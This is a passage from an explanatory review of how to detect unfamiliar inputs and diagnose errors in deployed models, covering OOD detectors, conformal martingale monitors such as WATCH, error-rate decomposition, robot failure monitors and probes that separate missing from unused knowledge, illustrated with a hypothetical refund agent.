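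Many photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 categories, show several objects, so a model can give low confidence to every label even when the image is familiar. Confidence scores separated such photographs from images of new categories with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Across 14 models, a confidence threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones.

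The problem also occurs with text. Li and colleagues tested a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, a task it performed with 96% accuracy. Judged by the model's confidence, more than 92% of the examples from each of two other datasets passed as familiar. One of these datasets, SNLI, poses the same task with different sentences, so the model's confidence may have been justified for many of them. Even so, that confidence doesn't show that the model was trained on this kind of text.

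They then tried the usual repairs:

| Repair | What Li and colleagues found |
|---|---|
| Combine confidence with feature distance | Helped on some models and datasets, with no consistent gain |
| Train the model to be unsure about sample outliers | Detected most new categories better, but lost over 10% accuracy on distorted familiar images |
| Add a label for "anything else" | Worked only for new inputs that resembled the examples given for that label |
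| Use larger models and more training data | Improved detection reliably but slowly |
| Model the probability of each input directly | Better models of the familiar data could be worse detectors |

The largest model tested was trained on internet-scale image data, but on the hardest comparison, any method based on its features would still have an error of more than 5%.

The last repair fails because the chance that an input is new depends on the ratio p(x | new) / p(x), where p(x) is the input's probability under the familiar data, and p(x) alone does not determine that ratio. Suppose familiar values cluster around 0, new ones cluster around 2, and both have the same spread. An accurate model of the familiar data rates −2 and 2 as equally unlikely, although −2 is almost certainly familiar and 2 may well be new. To do better, a detector needs some idea of what the new inputs will look like,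 which designers lack in a novel situation.

Li and colleagues call the approach fundamentally flawed. Their criticism is fair when the approach is used to detect novelty, but a score can still help prevent bad decisions even if it is a poor indicator of their cause.

### Flags on familiar mistakes

If low confidence and odd features often accompany errors of any kind, detectors should have trouble telling new inputs from familiar ones that the model gets wrong. LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection & Applications With Ablated Learned Temperature Energy*, tested this with four detectors and a model that sorts small images into ten categories. They compared new images first with familiar images that the model had classified correctly, and then with familiar ones it had misclassified. At a threshold with a 95% true positive rate, every detector's false positive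 rate more than doubled, from between 11% and 37% in the first comparison to between 39% and 85% in the second.

One detector learns from the model's mistakes during training, so it relies on unfamiliar inputs resembling those mistakes. In handwritten digit recognition, its AUROC was 0.96 when the model got 88% of its training images right. A few rounds of training later, the model got 98% right, which left few mistakes to learn from. The AUROC fell to 0.08, meaning the detector usually ranked new images as more familiar than the digits.

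Like Guérin and colleagues, Jaeger and colleagues argue for testing detectors on how well they catch errors. Their example is a classifier that tells apes from bears. Its inputs might include an ape of a kind missing from the training data, a meerkat, and a photograph of a house number. People can disagree about which of these are outliers, but the classifier's answer about the unfamiliar ape is either right or wrong. Jaeger and colleagues scored each method by the error rate among the answers it let through, averaged over all thresholds.

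None of the tested methods beat simple softmax confidence across the full range of conditions. Methods designed to detect new inputs did best only when the input was drastically different, like the house number. A developer who wants to detect mistakes should therefore probably start with confidence. But confidence falls for many reasons, so a method that detects mistakes better won't necessarily be better at identifying their cause.

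### Reading a flag

Suppose the refund agent handles 1,000 requests and an investigator later sorts them by hand. For simplicity, assume that every unfamiliar request is one the designers failed to anticipate, and that every error on such a request is a novel-situation failure.

| Requests | Number | Errors | Flagged errors | Unflagged errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 900 | 45 | 18 | 27 |
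| Unfamiliar | 100 | 30 | 27 | 3 |
| Total | 1,000 | 75 | 45 | 30 |

The detector flags 90% of the errors on unfamiliar requests, but 18 of the 45 errors it flags (40%) are not novel-situation failures. Of all 75 errors, 30 are novel-situation failures, so before looking at the flags, an investigator would give any error a 40% chance of being one. A flag raises this chance to 60% and the absence of a flag lowers it to 10%, so in this example a missing flag is stronger evidence than a flag.

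A perfect detector of unfamiliar requests would flag all 100 of them and nothing else, so a flag would be conclusive. This would help the shop diagnose errors, but the detector would be a worse alarm. It would catch only 30 of the 75 errors, compared with 45 for the imperfect detector, and would interrupt 70 correct decisions.

The figures also depend on how common unfamiliar requests are. If their number fell to 20 in 1,000 while the error rates and the detector's hit rates stayed the same, the detector would flag about 5 errors on unfamiliar requests and 20 on familiar ones. Nearly four in five flagged errors would then involve familiar requests. A shop that learned to trust its flags during the marketplace launch would therefore misread them a year later if unfamiliar requests had become this rare.

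The simplifying assumption was also generous, because an input can be unfamiliar in a way that has nothing to do with the error. Suppose a customer at an Antarctic research station asks for a refund on day 20, and the agent declines because it wrongly treats the refund window as 14 days. The detector flags the unfamiliar address, but the agent would have made the same mistake with a familiar one.

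### Checking the designers' assumptions

Novel-situation failures are defined by what the designers anticipated, so it makes sense to check inputs against what they wrote down. Dario and colleagues combined this check with two other monitors in their runway-detection system. The first monitor checks the aircraft's position and angles against written limits, such as a roll of no more than 10 degrees in either direction. The second measures properties of the image, including brightness and the number of edges, and flags values that are extreme compared with the training images. The third compares the model's internal activity with activity recorded when the model was right.

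Dario and colleagues keep the second and third monitors separate because an anomaly in the model's features or confidence could come from a strange input or from the model's misinterpretation of an ordinary one, and nobody can tell which. They would therefore count both scores described above as monitors of the model's errors, although researchers usually call them OOD detectors.

Separate monitors can give a more specific answer when they disagree. In the refund shop, they might behave like this:

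| Request | Written scope | Input alone | Model's features or confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketplace order, day 40 | Flag, if the scope lists permitted sellers | Flag, if the record shows the seller | Uncertain |
| Ordinary order, day 20; agent has learned 14 days | Pass | Pass | Probably pass |
| Gift-card order, covered by the policy but not by the training data | Pass | Flag | Uncertain |
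| Request in Welsh, which the training data cover | Flag, if the scope specifies English | Pass | Probably pass |

The gift-card order passes the first check and fails the second, which points to a gap in the training data. A combined alarm would not show which check failed.

Written checks cover only the assumptions that someone has written down. *Towards Illusions Awareness in Cyber-Physical System's Design* (2026), which concerns computer-controlled machines, separates explicit assumptions, which developers state, from implicit ones, which are built into the design without documentation and are hard to extract automatically. The assumption that the shop is always the seller was implicit, so no monitor would have checked it before the marketplace opened. After the first failures, the shop could write the assumption down and start checking it.

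A monitor can check a written assumption only if a sensor measures it. Dario and colleagues' written conditions required clear daylight without fog or rain, but their images came without weather data, so the first monitor could check only the aircraft's position and angles. That monitor could not detect the artificial fog they added to test images.

*AI Alignment as a Systems Problem* (2026) recommends that such monitors distinguish between established, violated and unknown conditions. An order with a blank seller field should count as unknown, because failing to detect a violation does not prove that the shop is the seller. A check can also go out of date, since a seller might change its policy after the agent reads it but before the agent pays the refund.

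A useful check requires more than stating the assumption. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a framework for robots, lists what designers should specify for each assumption. For the refund agent, the signal could be the seller field, read again for every order. If the field contained anything other than the shop's own name, the response would be to hand the request to a person before replying to the customer. The returns manager would have authority to resolve it.

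When there is no full specification, engineers can try to learn one. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) describes a method that runs a trained controller in simulation and learns a set of yes-or-no tests for when the controller is outside its operating domain. This can reveal unwritten limits, but they come from the system's behavior, not the designers' intentions. Applied to an agent with the 14-day rule, such a method might conclude that days 15 to 30 lie outside the agent's domain, and so mistake the agent's false belief for a limit on what it was designed to handle.

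### Monitors for robots

These problems arise in recent work on robots, where a monitor has to raise an alarm before the robot drops or breaks something. The robots follow learned policies, which are models that turn camera images into short sequences of movements.

*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) presents FIPER, a monitor that predicts failure only when it detects both unfamiliar observations and uncertain actions. To detect unfamiliar observations, it compares a fixed neural network with random weights to a second network trained to copy its outputs on successful runs. The copy is accurate for scenes like those in the successful runs and poor for others, so the gap between the two networks' outputs serves as a novelty score. To detect uncertain actions, FIPER samples many possible movement sequences and measures how scattered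 they are.

FIPER was tested on five tasks, including stacking blocks, folding a rope into a pretzel shape and pushing a chair, with changes such as different block sizes to create unfamiliar conditions. It raises an alarm only when both signs are present, and it caught 91% of failures and correctly passed 65% of successes. When either sign alone could raise the alarm, it caught every failure but passed only 5% of successes. Most of the gain from requiring both signs came from ignoring harmless novelty.

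FIPER's novelty score was higher on average for failures under familiar conditions than for successes under unfamiliar ones. This helps FIPER predict failure but makes the score a poor guide to whether the conditions were new. A likely reason is that errors themselves create unfamiliar scenes. If a robot knocks over a stack of blocks in an ordinary room, its mistake produces a scene that is absent from every successful run. An investigator would therefore need to know whether the score rose before or after the first bad movement.

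Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, describe a monitor that flags a possible failure when either of two measures is high. One is a Mahalanobis distance like the score above. The other is the disagreement between consecutive plans. The robot plans several movements ahead, carries out only the first few and then plans again, so a large disagreement where the plans overlap suggests that something is going wrong. They tested the monitor with two models on six physical tasks and in simulation. Plan disagreement was better at catching jerky movements, while the Mahalanobis distance tended to be better when the robot kept repeating a failed action.

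Seligmann and colleagues regard inconsistent plans, like distant features, as a typical sign of unfamiliar conditions, so plan disagreement does not by itself indicate bad knowledge. They also acknowledge that their monitor can miss a robot that confidently stops or ignores an instruction, because its features and plans may both look normal. Features and plans may also both look normal in the 14-day failure.

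Other monitors compare behavior with the task. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) uses a second model to judge whether the robot is making progress, given its video, assignment and time limit. *SAFE* (2025) trains a detector on runs that people have labeled as successes or failures, and tests it on tasks that were not in the training data. Both can catch failures that involve no obvious novelty, but neither identifies the cause. The next section covers monitors that track outcomes over many cases.

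### What is unfamiliar to a language model?

All these detectors need a reference set of familiar inputs. For a robot, this can be a few dozen successful runs. But the language model inside an agent has learned from an enormous amount of text, whose contents its developer may not disclose. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) notes that such broad training data blur the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

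Researchers sometimes avoid the problem by training a small model themselves. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) uses a model trained from scratch on simple, computer-generated stories that should contain no spelling mistakes, then adds typos to the test stories. The typos are almost certainly new to this model, whereas a commercial model has surely read millions of them.

*Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models* (2026) proposes judging familiarity separately for each stage of training. Language models usually learn from general text, then from examples of instructions and responses, then from feedback on their answers, and sometimes from further training for a particular job. An input x is out of distribution for stage k if its probability under that stage's data is below a chosen threshold, p_k(x) < τ_k.

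The underlying model was probably trained on a lot of text about online marketplaces and their sellers' return policies, so the marketplace order is familiar from the first stage of training. If the shop later trained the agent on the shop's own past orders, the marketplace order is unfamiliar relative to that later training. The agent may therefore have had the relevant general knowledge and failed to apply it, which calls for a different repair from teaching it what a marketplace is. A later section addresses whether a language model's uncertainty about its own answers can reveal such knowledge.

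The shop cannot inspect the first stage's data, but it can keep a record of the requests it used to test the agent. Comparing new requests with that record would show whether the shop had tried this kind of case, though not whether the model had ever read anything similar. Whether the shop had tried it is closer to what an investigator needs to know about a novel situation.

Text can also look familiar when the task has changed. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that a language model may face new goals, tools or hidden assumptions as well as new inputs, and that its own behavior affects its later inputs. A customer of an outside seller may write the same message as a customer of the shop. If the agent wrongly refuses the request, the customer's angry reply may be the first unfamiliar text in the conversation, so a detector that reads only the messages would flag it one step after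 the error.

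## Can outcome data separate new inputs from wrong rules?

The refund shop can audit some of its agent's decisions, comparing them with the correct ones over hundreds of cases, and check separately whether the requests have changed. When correct answers arrive quickly, these two checks can distinguish new kinds of request from changed rules. But they only detect change, so they miss a rule that was wrong from the first day. They also can't explain a single failure, because they describe cases as a group.

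### From surprising outcomes to an alarm

WATCH, Prinster and colleagues' monitoring method, first scores how wrong each prediction was. For a model that picks a label, the score is 1 minus the probability the model gave to the correct label. If the refund agent gives "decline" a 95% probability and "pay" 5%, and an auditor finds that it should have paid, the score is 0.95.

WATCH then ranks the new score among those of earlier audited cases, which form the calibration set. The rank gives a *conformal p-value*:

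p = (G + u·T) / (n + 1)

Here n is the number of calibration cases, G is the number with a higher score than the new case, and T is the number of scores equal to the new one, counting the new one itself. The random number u, between 0 and 1, breaks ties. If 4 of 99 calibration scores are higher than the new score and none are equal to it, p lies between 0.04 and 0.05. A low p-value means an unusually bad miss. If nothing has changed, the p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

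One low p-value proves little, because about 1 in 20 will fall below 0.05 anyway. WATCH combines many of them through a kind of betting. An imaginary gambler starts with $1 and bets on each p-value before seeing it. The p-value then multiplies the gambler's money by

h(p) = 1 + ε(p − 0.5)

where ε is −1 for a bet on low values, 1 for a bet on high values and 0 for no bet. With ε = −1, a p-value of 0.04 multiplies the money by 1.46, and a p-value of 0.90 multiplies it by 0.60. If the p-values really are evenly spread, the average multiplier is 1 whatever the bet, so the gambler can't expect to profit. Statisticians call the gambler's wealth a *test martingale*. A large fortune is evidence that something has changed.

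WATCH raises an alarm when the wealth M_t reaches c times its starting value M_0. If nothing has changed, then

P(M_t / M_0 ≥ c at any time t) ≤ 1/c

With c = 100, the monitor has at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm, however long it runs. A shop that instead ran an ordinary significance test at the 1% level every week would almost certainly get a false alarm eventually.

### Two monitors and a diagnostic rule

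The monitor described so far would react to any change in the scores, including a harmless one. WATCH therefore runs a second martingale on the inputs alone, scoring each input by its distance from similar past inputs. When this second monitor detects a change, the outcome monitor starts reweighting its calibration set to resemble the new traffic. If international orders double their share, each past international order counts twice as much. The weight for an input x is g(x)/f(x), its probability now divided by its probability before, which WATCH estimates with a classifier trained to distinguish old inputs from new ones.

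After reweighting, the outcome monitor tests two assumptions together: that the right answer for each kind of input is unchanged, and that the weights are accurate. Prinster and colleagues read the two monitors as follows (the refund examples are added here):

| Input monitor | Outcome monitor | Diagnosis | Refund example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | Quiet | Mild covariate shift | January rush of unwanted presents |
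| Alarm | Alarm | Extreme covariate shift | Marketplace orders, if the record shows the seller |
| Quiet | Alarm | Concept shift | Shop cuts its window from 30 days to 21 |
| Quiet | Quiet | No change detected | The 14-day failure |

The second row is the closest to a novel-situation failure, and the third is a wrong-knowledge failure. But if the order record omits the seller, only the outcome monitor reacts to marketplace orders, and the rule labels a novel-situation failure "concept shift".

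Prinster and colleagues tested how quickly WATCH detects concept shifts on three datasets, covering medical spending, bike rentals and superconducting materials. They created the shifts by altering the correct answers for certain inputs. They compared WATCH with a 2021 method by Podkopaev and Ramdas that directly tracks how often the correct answer falls outside the model's predicted range. Both methods allowed a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm. The table gives the number of cases between the shift and the alarm, averaged over 200 runs.

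| Dataset | WATCH | Same martingale without reweighting | Direct tracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 115 | 537 |
| Bike rentals | 190 | 192 | 603 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 170 | 803 |

WATCH was at least three times as fast as direct tracking. Reweighting did not contribute to the speed, but it reduced unnecessary alarms. When the medical data shifted toward younger, better-educated patients, predictions stayed as reliable as before, and the ordinary martingale raised an alarm while WATCH did not. The speed advantage shrank under a looser standard that allows, on average, no more than one false alarm per 20,000 cases. WATCH then took 102, 156 and 143 cases on the three datasets, compared with 111, 154 and 193 for direct tracking.

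The evidence for the diagnostic rule is weaker. Prinster and colleagues simulated a mild covariate shift, an extreme one and a concept shift in the medical data, and the two monitors behaved as the rule predicts. They plotted averages over 200 runs, which don't show how often the rule would misdiagnose a single deployment.

A double alarm can also come from a weak classifier. In one simulation, a straight line could not separate the old inputs from the new ones. WATCH estimated the weights poorly and raised an alarm when it used logistic regression, which can only draw straight lines. When it used a small neural network instead, it adapted to the same shift without raising an alarm. An investigator who saw only the first result would have mistaken a poor choice of classifier for an extreme shift.

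The 1/c bound is also only approximate in practice. To save computation, WATCH stops adding cases to its calibration set once it starts reweighting. All later p-values then depend on the same set, so they are not fully independent, and the bound is exact only if that set perfectly represents the original scores.

In these speed tests the change came early, 100 cases after deployment. A refund agent might handle thousands of requests before a policy changes. Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026) show in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* that late changes can take longer to detect. A standard martingale ranks each score among all the scores so far, so cases from after the change join the comparison group and begin to look typical. An alternative with a fixed comparison group avoids this, but its bets lose money before the change. Its median delay grew roughly ninefold when the change came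 after 4,000 ordinary cases. Liu and colleagues divide the starting money among many betting strategies that begin at different times, so that one starts just after the change with its money intact. When the change came after 4,000 to 8,000 ordinary cases, their monitor detected it two to five times as fast as the earlier monitors. They tested it on scores computed from inputs, so it would improve only the detection of changed inputs.

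### When inputs and answers change together

WATCH's rule has no separate result for a change in both inputs and answers. *What Changed?* (Oda, 2026) measures each change. Two classifiers predict whether a case comes from the old period or the new one. The first uses only the input, and the second also uses the correct answer. If the answer improves the prediction, the rule linking inputs to answers has changed. For example, after the shop cuts its window to 21 days, a correct refusal on day 25 shows that the request is from the new period.

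With Z for the period, X for the input and Y for the correct answer, the method rests on an exact identity:

I(Z; X, Y) = I(Z; X) + I(Z; Y | X)

I stands for mutual information, the amount that one thing reveals about another. The first term on the right measures the change in inputs, and the second measures the change in answers. A companion paper, *Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators* (Oda, 2026), proves that the second term is zero when only the inputs have changed. If only the rule has changed and each input has one right answer, the second term equals ln 2 times the share of inputs whose answer is different. For example, if 10% of refund requests arrive between days 22 and 30, cutting the refund window to 21 days makes the second term about 0.07.

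The two terms sum to at most ln 2, about 0.69, the value at which the period is fully known. When the inputs alone identify the period, the answers add no information about it, so the second term is small whether or not the rule has changed. Oda's monitor reports "incomparable" when the first term exceeds 90% of the maximum. This would be correct if almost every recent order came from the marketplace, since the old data contain no answers for such orders.

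But the monitor gives one verdict for all traffic. If marketplace orders make up a fifth of recent traffic and nothing else has changed, the first term is only about 0.07, or 11% of its maximum. The monitor would not report "incomparable", even though there are no old answers to compare with for that fifth of orders.

Oda also built a version of WATCH from its published code and compared the two monitors on simulated data. When WATCH detected a change, it always identified the type correctly. It was also much faster on abrupt changes, needing 34 to 51 cases for one such rule change, while Oda's monitor took 500 to 1,650 cases across the tests. However, WATCH missed three of five subtler rule changes and raised false alarms on two of five unchanged streams, while Oda's monitor made neither kind of error. These comparisons involve few runs and Oda's own version of WATCH, so they are better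 evidence of a trade-off between speed and reliability than of exact error rates.

Each simulated change affected either inputs or answers, but not both. Oda then tested INSECTS, a set of sensor recordings of insects at controlled temperatures with five known change points, and found that all five changes affected both. If deployed agents face similar mixtures, a monitor that can give only one label will often leave out part of the cause. The two monitors would also tend to give different labels, because WATCH labels a double alarm an extreme covariate shift, while Oda's monitor reports a changed rule whenever the evidence for one is strong enough.

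Some researchers define concept shift in the opposite direction, as a change in the inputs that go with each label, P(x|y). *Testing for concept shift online* (Vovk, 2020) uses the term this way, and uses "label shift" for a change in how common each label is. These definitions suit problems in which the label causes the input. For example, a new strain of flu with different symptoms is a concept shift, while an ordinary flu epidemic is a label shift.

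Vovk ran one martingale for concept shift and one for label shift, and proved that their product is a valid test for change of any kind. The total evidence therefore splits exactly into a concept part and a label part. On 9,298 images of handwritten digits, the concept martingale grew to about 10¹⁰ times its starting value, and the label martingale to more than 10¹⁸ times. Vovk concluded that label shift alone could explain the change in the dataset, but other ways of scoring the images often gave different results.

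In the refund shop, cutting the refund window from 30 days to 21 would register in both of Vovk's martingales. Fewer requests would qualify for a refund, which is a label shift, and the qualifying requests would no longer include any from days 22 to 30, which is a concept shift. Prinster and colleagues would call the same change a pure concept shift. An investigator should therefore check which definition a monitor uses before interpreting its diagnosis.

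### Splitting a rise in errors

A monitor can detect that something changed without measuring how much each change added to a model's error rate. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) divides the increase into three parts.

Suppose the refund agent's records look like this:

| Order type | Share in training | Errors in training | Share in deployment | Errors in deployment |
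|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic | 80% | 2% | 40% | 2% |
| International | 20% | 10% | 40% | 20% |
| Marketplace | 0% | – | 20% | 50% |
| All orders | 100% | 3.6% | 100% | 18.8% |

The error rate has risen by 15.2 points. To split the rise, Cai and colleagues introduce a reference mix S that contains only the kinds of input found in both periods. Here we can use half domestic and half international orders. With P for training, Q for deployment, and R_P and R_Q for the error rates in each period, the rise is

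(E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P]) + E_S[R_Q − R_P] + (E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q])

where E is an average over the mix in its subscript. The calculation has three steps:

1. Keep the training error rates but switch to the reference mix. The average becomes (2% + 10%) / 2 = 6%, which is 2.4 points above 3.6%. This is the effect of receiving more of the harder familiar orders.
2. Keep the reference mix but switch to the deployment error rates. The average becomes (2% + 20%) / 2 = 11%, a further 5.0 points. This is the effect of changed answers.
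3. Switch to the actual deployment mix. The average becomes 18.8%, a further 7.8 points. This is the effect of new inputs.

About half of the rise therefore comes from marketplace orders. But the split depends on the reference mix:

| Reference mix | Changed mix | Changed answers | New inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half domestic, half international | 2.4 | 5.0 | 7.8 |
| Two-thirds domestic, one-third international | 1.1 | 3.3 | 10.8 |
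| International only | 6.4 | 10.0 | −1.2 |

Cai and colleagues recommend weighting each input in proportion to p·q/(p + q), where p and q are its probabilities in training and deployment, which gives the second row. They report that reasonable choices of reference lead to similar conclusions in practice, and new inputs do matter most in both of the first two rows. The third row uses an extreme reference, but it shows that "5 points came from changed answers" is meaningless unless the reference mix is also stated.

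The method was tested on models trained on census data to predict who has a job. One model was trained only on people aged 25 or younger and then tested on the general population. The method correctly attributed 17.2 points of lost accuracy to rare or unseen inputs and almost none to changes in the correct answers.

Another model was trained on West Virginia residents without data on their education, and it did worse in Maryland, where people tend to be more educated. The method attributed 6.3 of the about 8.4 lost points to changed answers. But the change came from the missing education column. When Cai and colleagues added it and retrained the model on West Virginia data, accuracy in Maryland rose from 61% to 70%. The extra international errors in the refund shop could have a similar explanation. The rules may have changed, or more orders may be coming from a country that the agent always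 handled badly. In the second case, adding a country column would shift the errors from "changed answers" to "changed mix".

The result also depends on how the model represents its inputs. Cai and colleagues compared two satellite-image classifiers using the same images and correct labels. Both lost about 7 points of accuracy on later images. Using each model's internal features as the inputs, the researchers attributed nearly all of the first model's loss to changed inputs. The second model was trained to represent old and new images alike, and they attributed most of its loss (5.3 points) to changed answers. When the diagnosis uses an agent's own features, "changed answers" may mean only that the agent has stopped distinguishing two kinds of input.

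A single performance figure can hide a change. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) splits a change in a chosen metric into a part due to changed concepts and a part due to changes in how common each label is. It warns that opposite changes can cancel out. If the refund agent starts approving more valid requests but also more invalid ones, the overall score might stay the same, leaving the method no change to split.

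### Late and missing outcomes

All these methods except the input monitors need the correct answers. When Oda delayed those answers by 1,000 cases, a rule change was detected 2,300 cases after it happened instead of 1,300. With a delay of 2,000 cases, it was detected after 3,300. The delays did not affect detection of changed inputs.

This difference can produce a temporary misdiagnosis. Suppose audits take a month. When the marketplace opens, the input monitor may detect the new sellers within days, before the outcome monitor has any audit results for them. For several weeks the two monitors would indicate a mild covariate shift, although half of the marketplace decisions are wrong.

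The shop may never learn some outcomes. Customers complain about wrongful refusals but seldom about refunds they should not have received, so complaints alone would undercount wrongly granted refunds. Auditing a random sample of decisions avoids this bias but takes staff time. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) considers substitute measures to use while true outcomes are pending. A substitute based on the agent's confidence would be quick, but it would miss any rule that the agent applies confidently and wrongly.

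### One refusal among many

An alarm from WATCH is evidence about a whole series of outcomes, not a single failure. With the betting function above, one p-value can multiply the gambler's money by at most 1.5, so it takes at least 12 outcomes to turn $1 into $100.

Splitting the error rate has the same limitation. Suppose an investigator picks one wrongly decided international order from the worked example. The error rate for international orders was 10% in training and is now 20%. If the old causes still produce 10 errors per 100 orders, there is an even chance that this error came from whatever changed. The records could support that estimate, but only a closer look at the order could show whether the change caused this error.

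The marketplace errors all involve a new kind of order, so they seem easier. But an agent with a false 14-day rule would wrongly refuse some of those orders for the same reason that it refuses ordinary ones, and the "new inputs" term would include those refusals too.

### Rules that were wrong from the first day

In the 14-day failure, nothing changes between calibration and deployment. Suppose the agent's rule makes it wrongly refuse 5% of requests in the calibration set and after deployment, and these are its worst errors. Each new wrongful refusal gets a p-value below about 0.05, but 5% of cases should get p-values that low even when nothing has changed. The p-values stay evenly spread, so the gambler makes no money and WATCH raises no alarm. The decomposition would also miss the failure, because it explains only the rise in errors and these refusals are equally common in both periods.

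The shop can still use the calibration data to find the false rule if auditors supplied the correct answers based on the policy. It can read through the agent's errors before deployment and notice that they fall between days 15 and 30. If the shop instead took the agent's earlier decisions as correct, the wrongful refusals would not appear as errors.

An old false rule can also become harmful when the inputs change. In the overseas delivery example, the 14-day rule rarely mattered until marketplace buyers began asking for refunds around day 20. The right answer to a day-20 request was always to pay. If the calibration set contains enough of these requests, WATCH gives them more weight, which accounts for the extra errors, and the outcome monitor is designed not to raise an alarm. The diagnosis would be a mild covariate shift, even as wrongful refusals increased. If there are too few of these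 requests to reweight, both monitors might raise an alarm, and the diagnosis would be an extreme covariate shift. Neither diagnosis would identify the 14-day rule as the problem.

### Applications to language-model agents

Prinster and colleagues tested WATCH on tables and images and left AI agents to future work. The nearest application to agents is *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025), which monitors one run at a time. A second model, the verifier, scores the agent's progress after every step. E-valuator then computes

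M_t = p₀(s₁, …, s_t) / p₁(s₁, …, s_t)

where p₀ is the probability of those scores in runs that fail and p₁ is their probability in runs that succeed. It learns this ratio from a few hundred labeled runs and raises an alarm when the ratio crosses a threshold. Because the ratio is only an estimate, Sadhuka and colleagues set the threshold from the highest values that successful runs reached. This keeps the false-alarm rate below a chosen level with high probability.

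In tests with three agents on six datasets, E-valuator controlled false alarms and caught failures better than the alternatives tried. On one dataset, stopping doubtful runs early preserved 90% of the agent's accuracy while the agent processed and produced 80% as much text.

E-valuator distinguishes success from failure but does not identify the cause of a failure. In principle, a developer could replace its two groups with novel-situation failures and wrong-knowledge failures. That would require labeled examples of both, and past novel situations may not resemble the next one. The verifier's scores would also have to differ between the groups because, as Sadhuka and colleagues point out, no test can beat guessing if the scores follow the same pattern in both. A verifier might well give similar scores to two polite, well-reasoned refusals even if their causes differed.

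Other recent work monitors language models across many requests. Much like WATCH, *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) uses a separate detector of changed inputs to trigger reweighting, here for models that screen harmful content. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) compares models trained on older prompts with models trained on prompts from the same period as the test. As the time gap grew, the prompts changed more and the older models lost more often. This is good evidence that aging training data hurts performance, but weaker evidence that unfamiliar prompts are the cause, because newer training data may also contain newer answers.

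WATCH assumes that the model stays the same while the world changes, but developers edit an agent's instructions, and the company that supplies the underlying model may update it. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a fixed baseline may be inadequate when deployed agents learn or drift. If an update gave the refund agent a false 14-day rule, errors would rise even though the requests and correct answers stayed the same. Only the outcome monitor would raise an alarm, so WATCH's rule would wrongly indicate a concept shift when the shop's policy had not changed. A shop that records the agent's version with each decision could check whether the agent had changed before looking for a change in the world.

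## Can a language model's missing knowledge be told from its wrong knowledge?

The refund agent's record of decisions can show that it keeps declining day-20 requests, but not what the underlying model has learned about the refund window. Investigators can test that more directly by questioning the model many times or measuring its internal activity as it answers.

As with Meta-AQUA, the knowledge behind a false answer can be absent, false, or correct but unused. In the last case, an agent might answer "30 days" to a plain question about the policy but apply 14 days when a customer's long, angry message mentions a two-week holiday. Current tests are fairly good at finding correct knowledge that went unused, but much worse at telling false knowledge from missing knowledge.

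### Six answers to one question

Researchers call a fluent false statement by a language model a *hallucination*. *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2024) divides hallucinations into HK−, where the model does not hold the correct answer, and HK+, where it holds the correct answer but still gives a wrong one.

To test whether a model held an answer, they showed it three sample questions with answers and then asked the real question six times. For one response the model chose its most likely word at every step, and the other five included some randomness. If all six responses matched the known correct answer, they counted the model as holding it. If none did, they put the question in HK−. They set aside the questions in between, about 5% of the total. Changing the randomness, the number of responses or their length made little difference,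 and any two versions of the test classified 92% to 94% of questions the same way on average.

The test covered three small open models (Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B) and two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, the second of which comes from Google searches. In *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up that uses the same test, each model got all six responses right for about two-thirds of the TriviaQA questions and none right for about 30%. The proportions were roughly reversed on Natural Questions.

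The next step was to look for errors on questions that a model could answer. Simhi and colleagues asked those questions again with four kinds of prompt:

| Prompt | Errors on questions the model could answer |
|---|---|
| An instruction to be accurate | 4–12% |
| A request for help in the voice of some character | 4–13% |
| A story, with typos, about a weak student taking a hard test | 4–14% |
| Three earlier questions with wrong answers | 11–24% |

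Llama, for example, correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but switched to the Arctic fox when instructed to be truthful and "meticulously accurate". The instruction may not have caused the switch, because the new prompt also contained one sample question instead of three.

The procedure is called WACK, for "Wrong Answers despite having Correct Knowledge", and it produces a separate labeled dataset for each model. Separate datasets matter because models differ in what they know and where they make mistakes. Of the TriviaQA questions that at least one of two models could answer, both could answer about 80%, but their HK+ errors overlapped by only 10% to 36%. Detectors trained on generic lists of true and false answers were always worse at catching a model's HK+ errors than detectors trained on its own dataset. A shop therefore could not rely on a test built for another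 model, and might have to rebuild its own after every model update.

Simhi and colleagues also found that adding an instruction to answer factually "regardless of any issues in the text" led the models to correct between 9% and 51% of HK+ errors, but no more than about 3% of HK− errors.

Finally, they trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, which are the numbers the model computes while processing text. The probe sorted answers into three categories, correct, HK+ and HK−, with equal numbers of each, so guessing would be right 33% of the time. It was right 60% to 70% of the time when the HK+ errors came from prompts with wrong sample answers, and about 50% of the time with the other prompts. The activations carry some information about the cause of an error, but an investigator who relied on this probe to explain a single incident would often be wrong.

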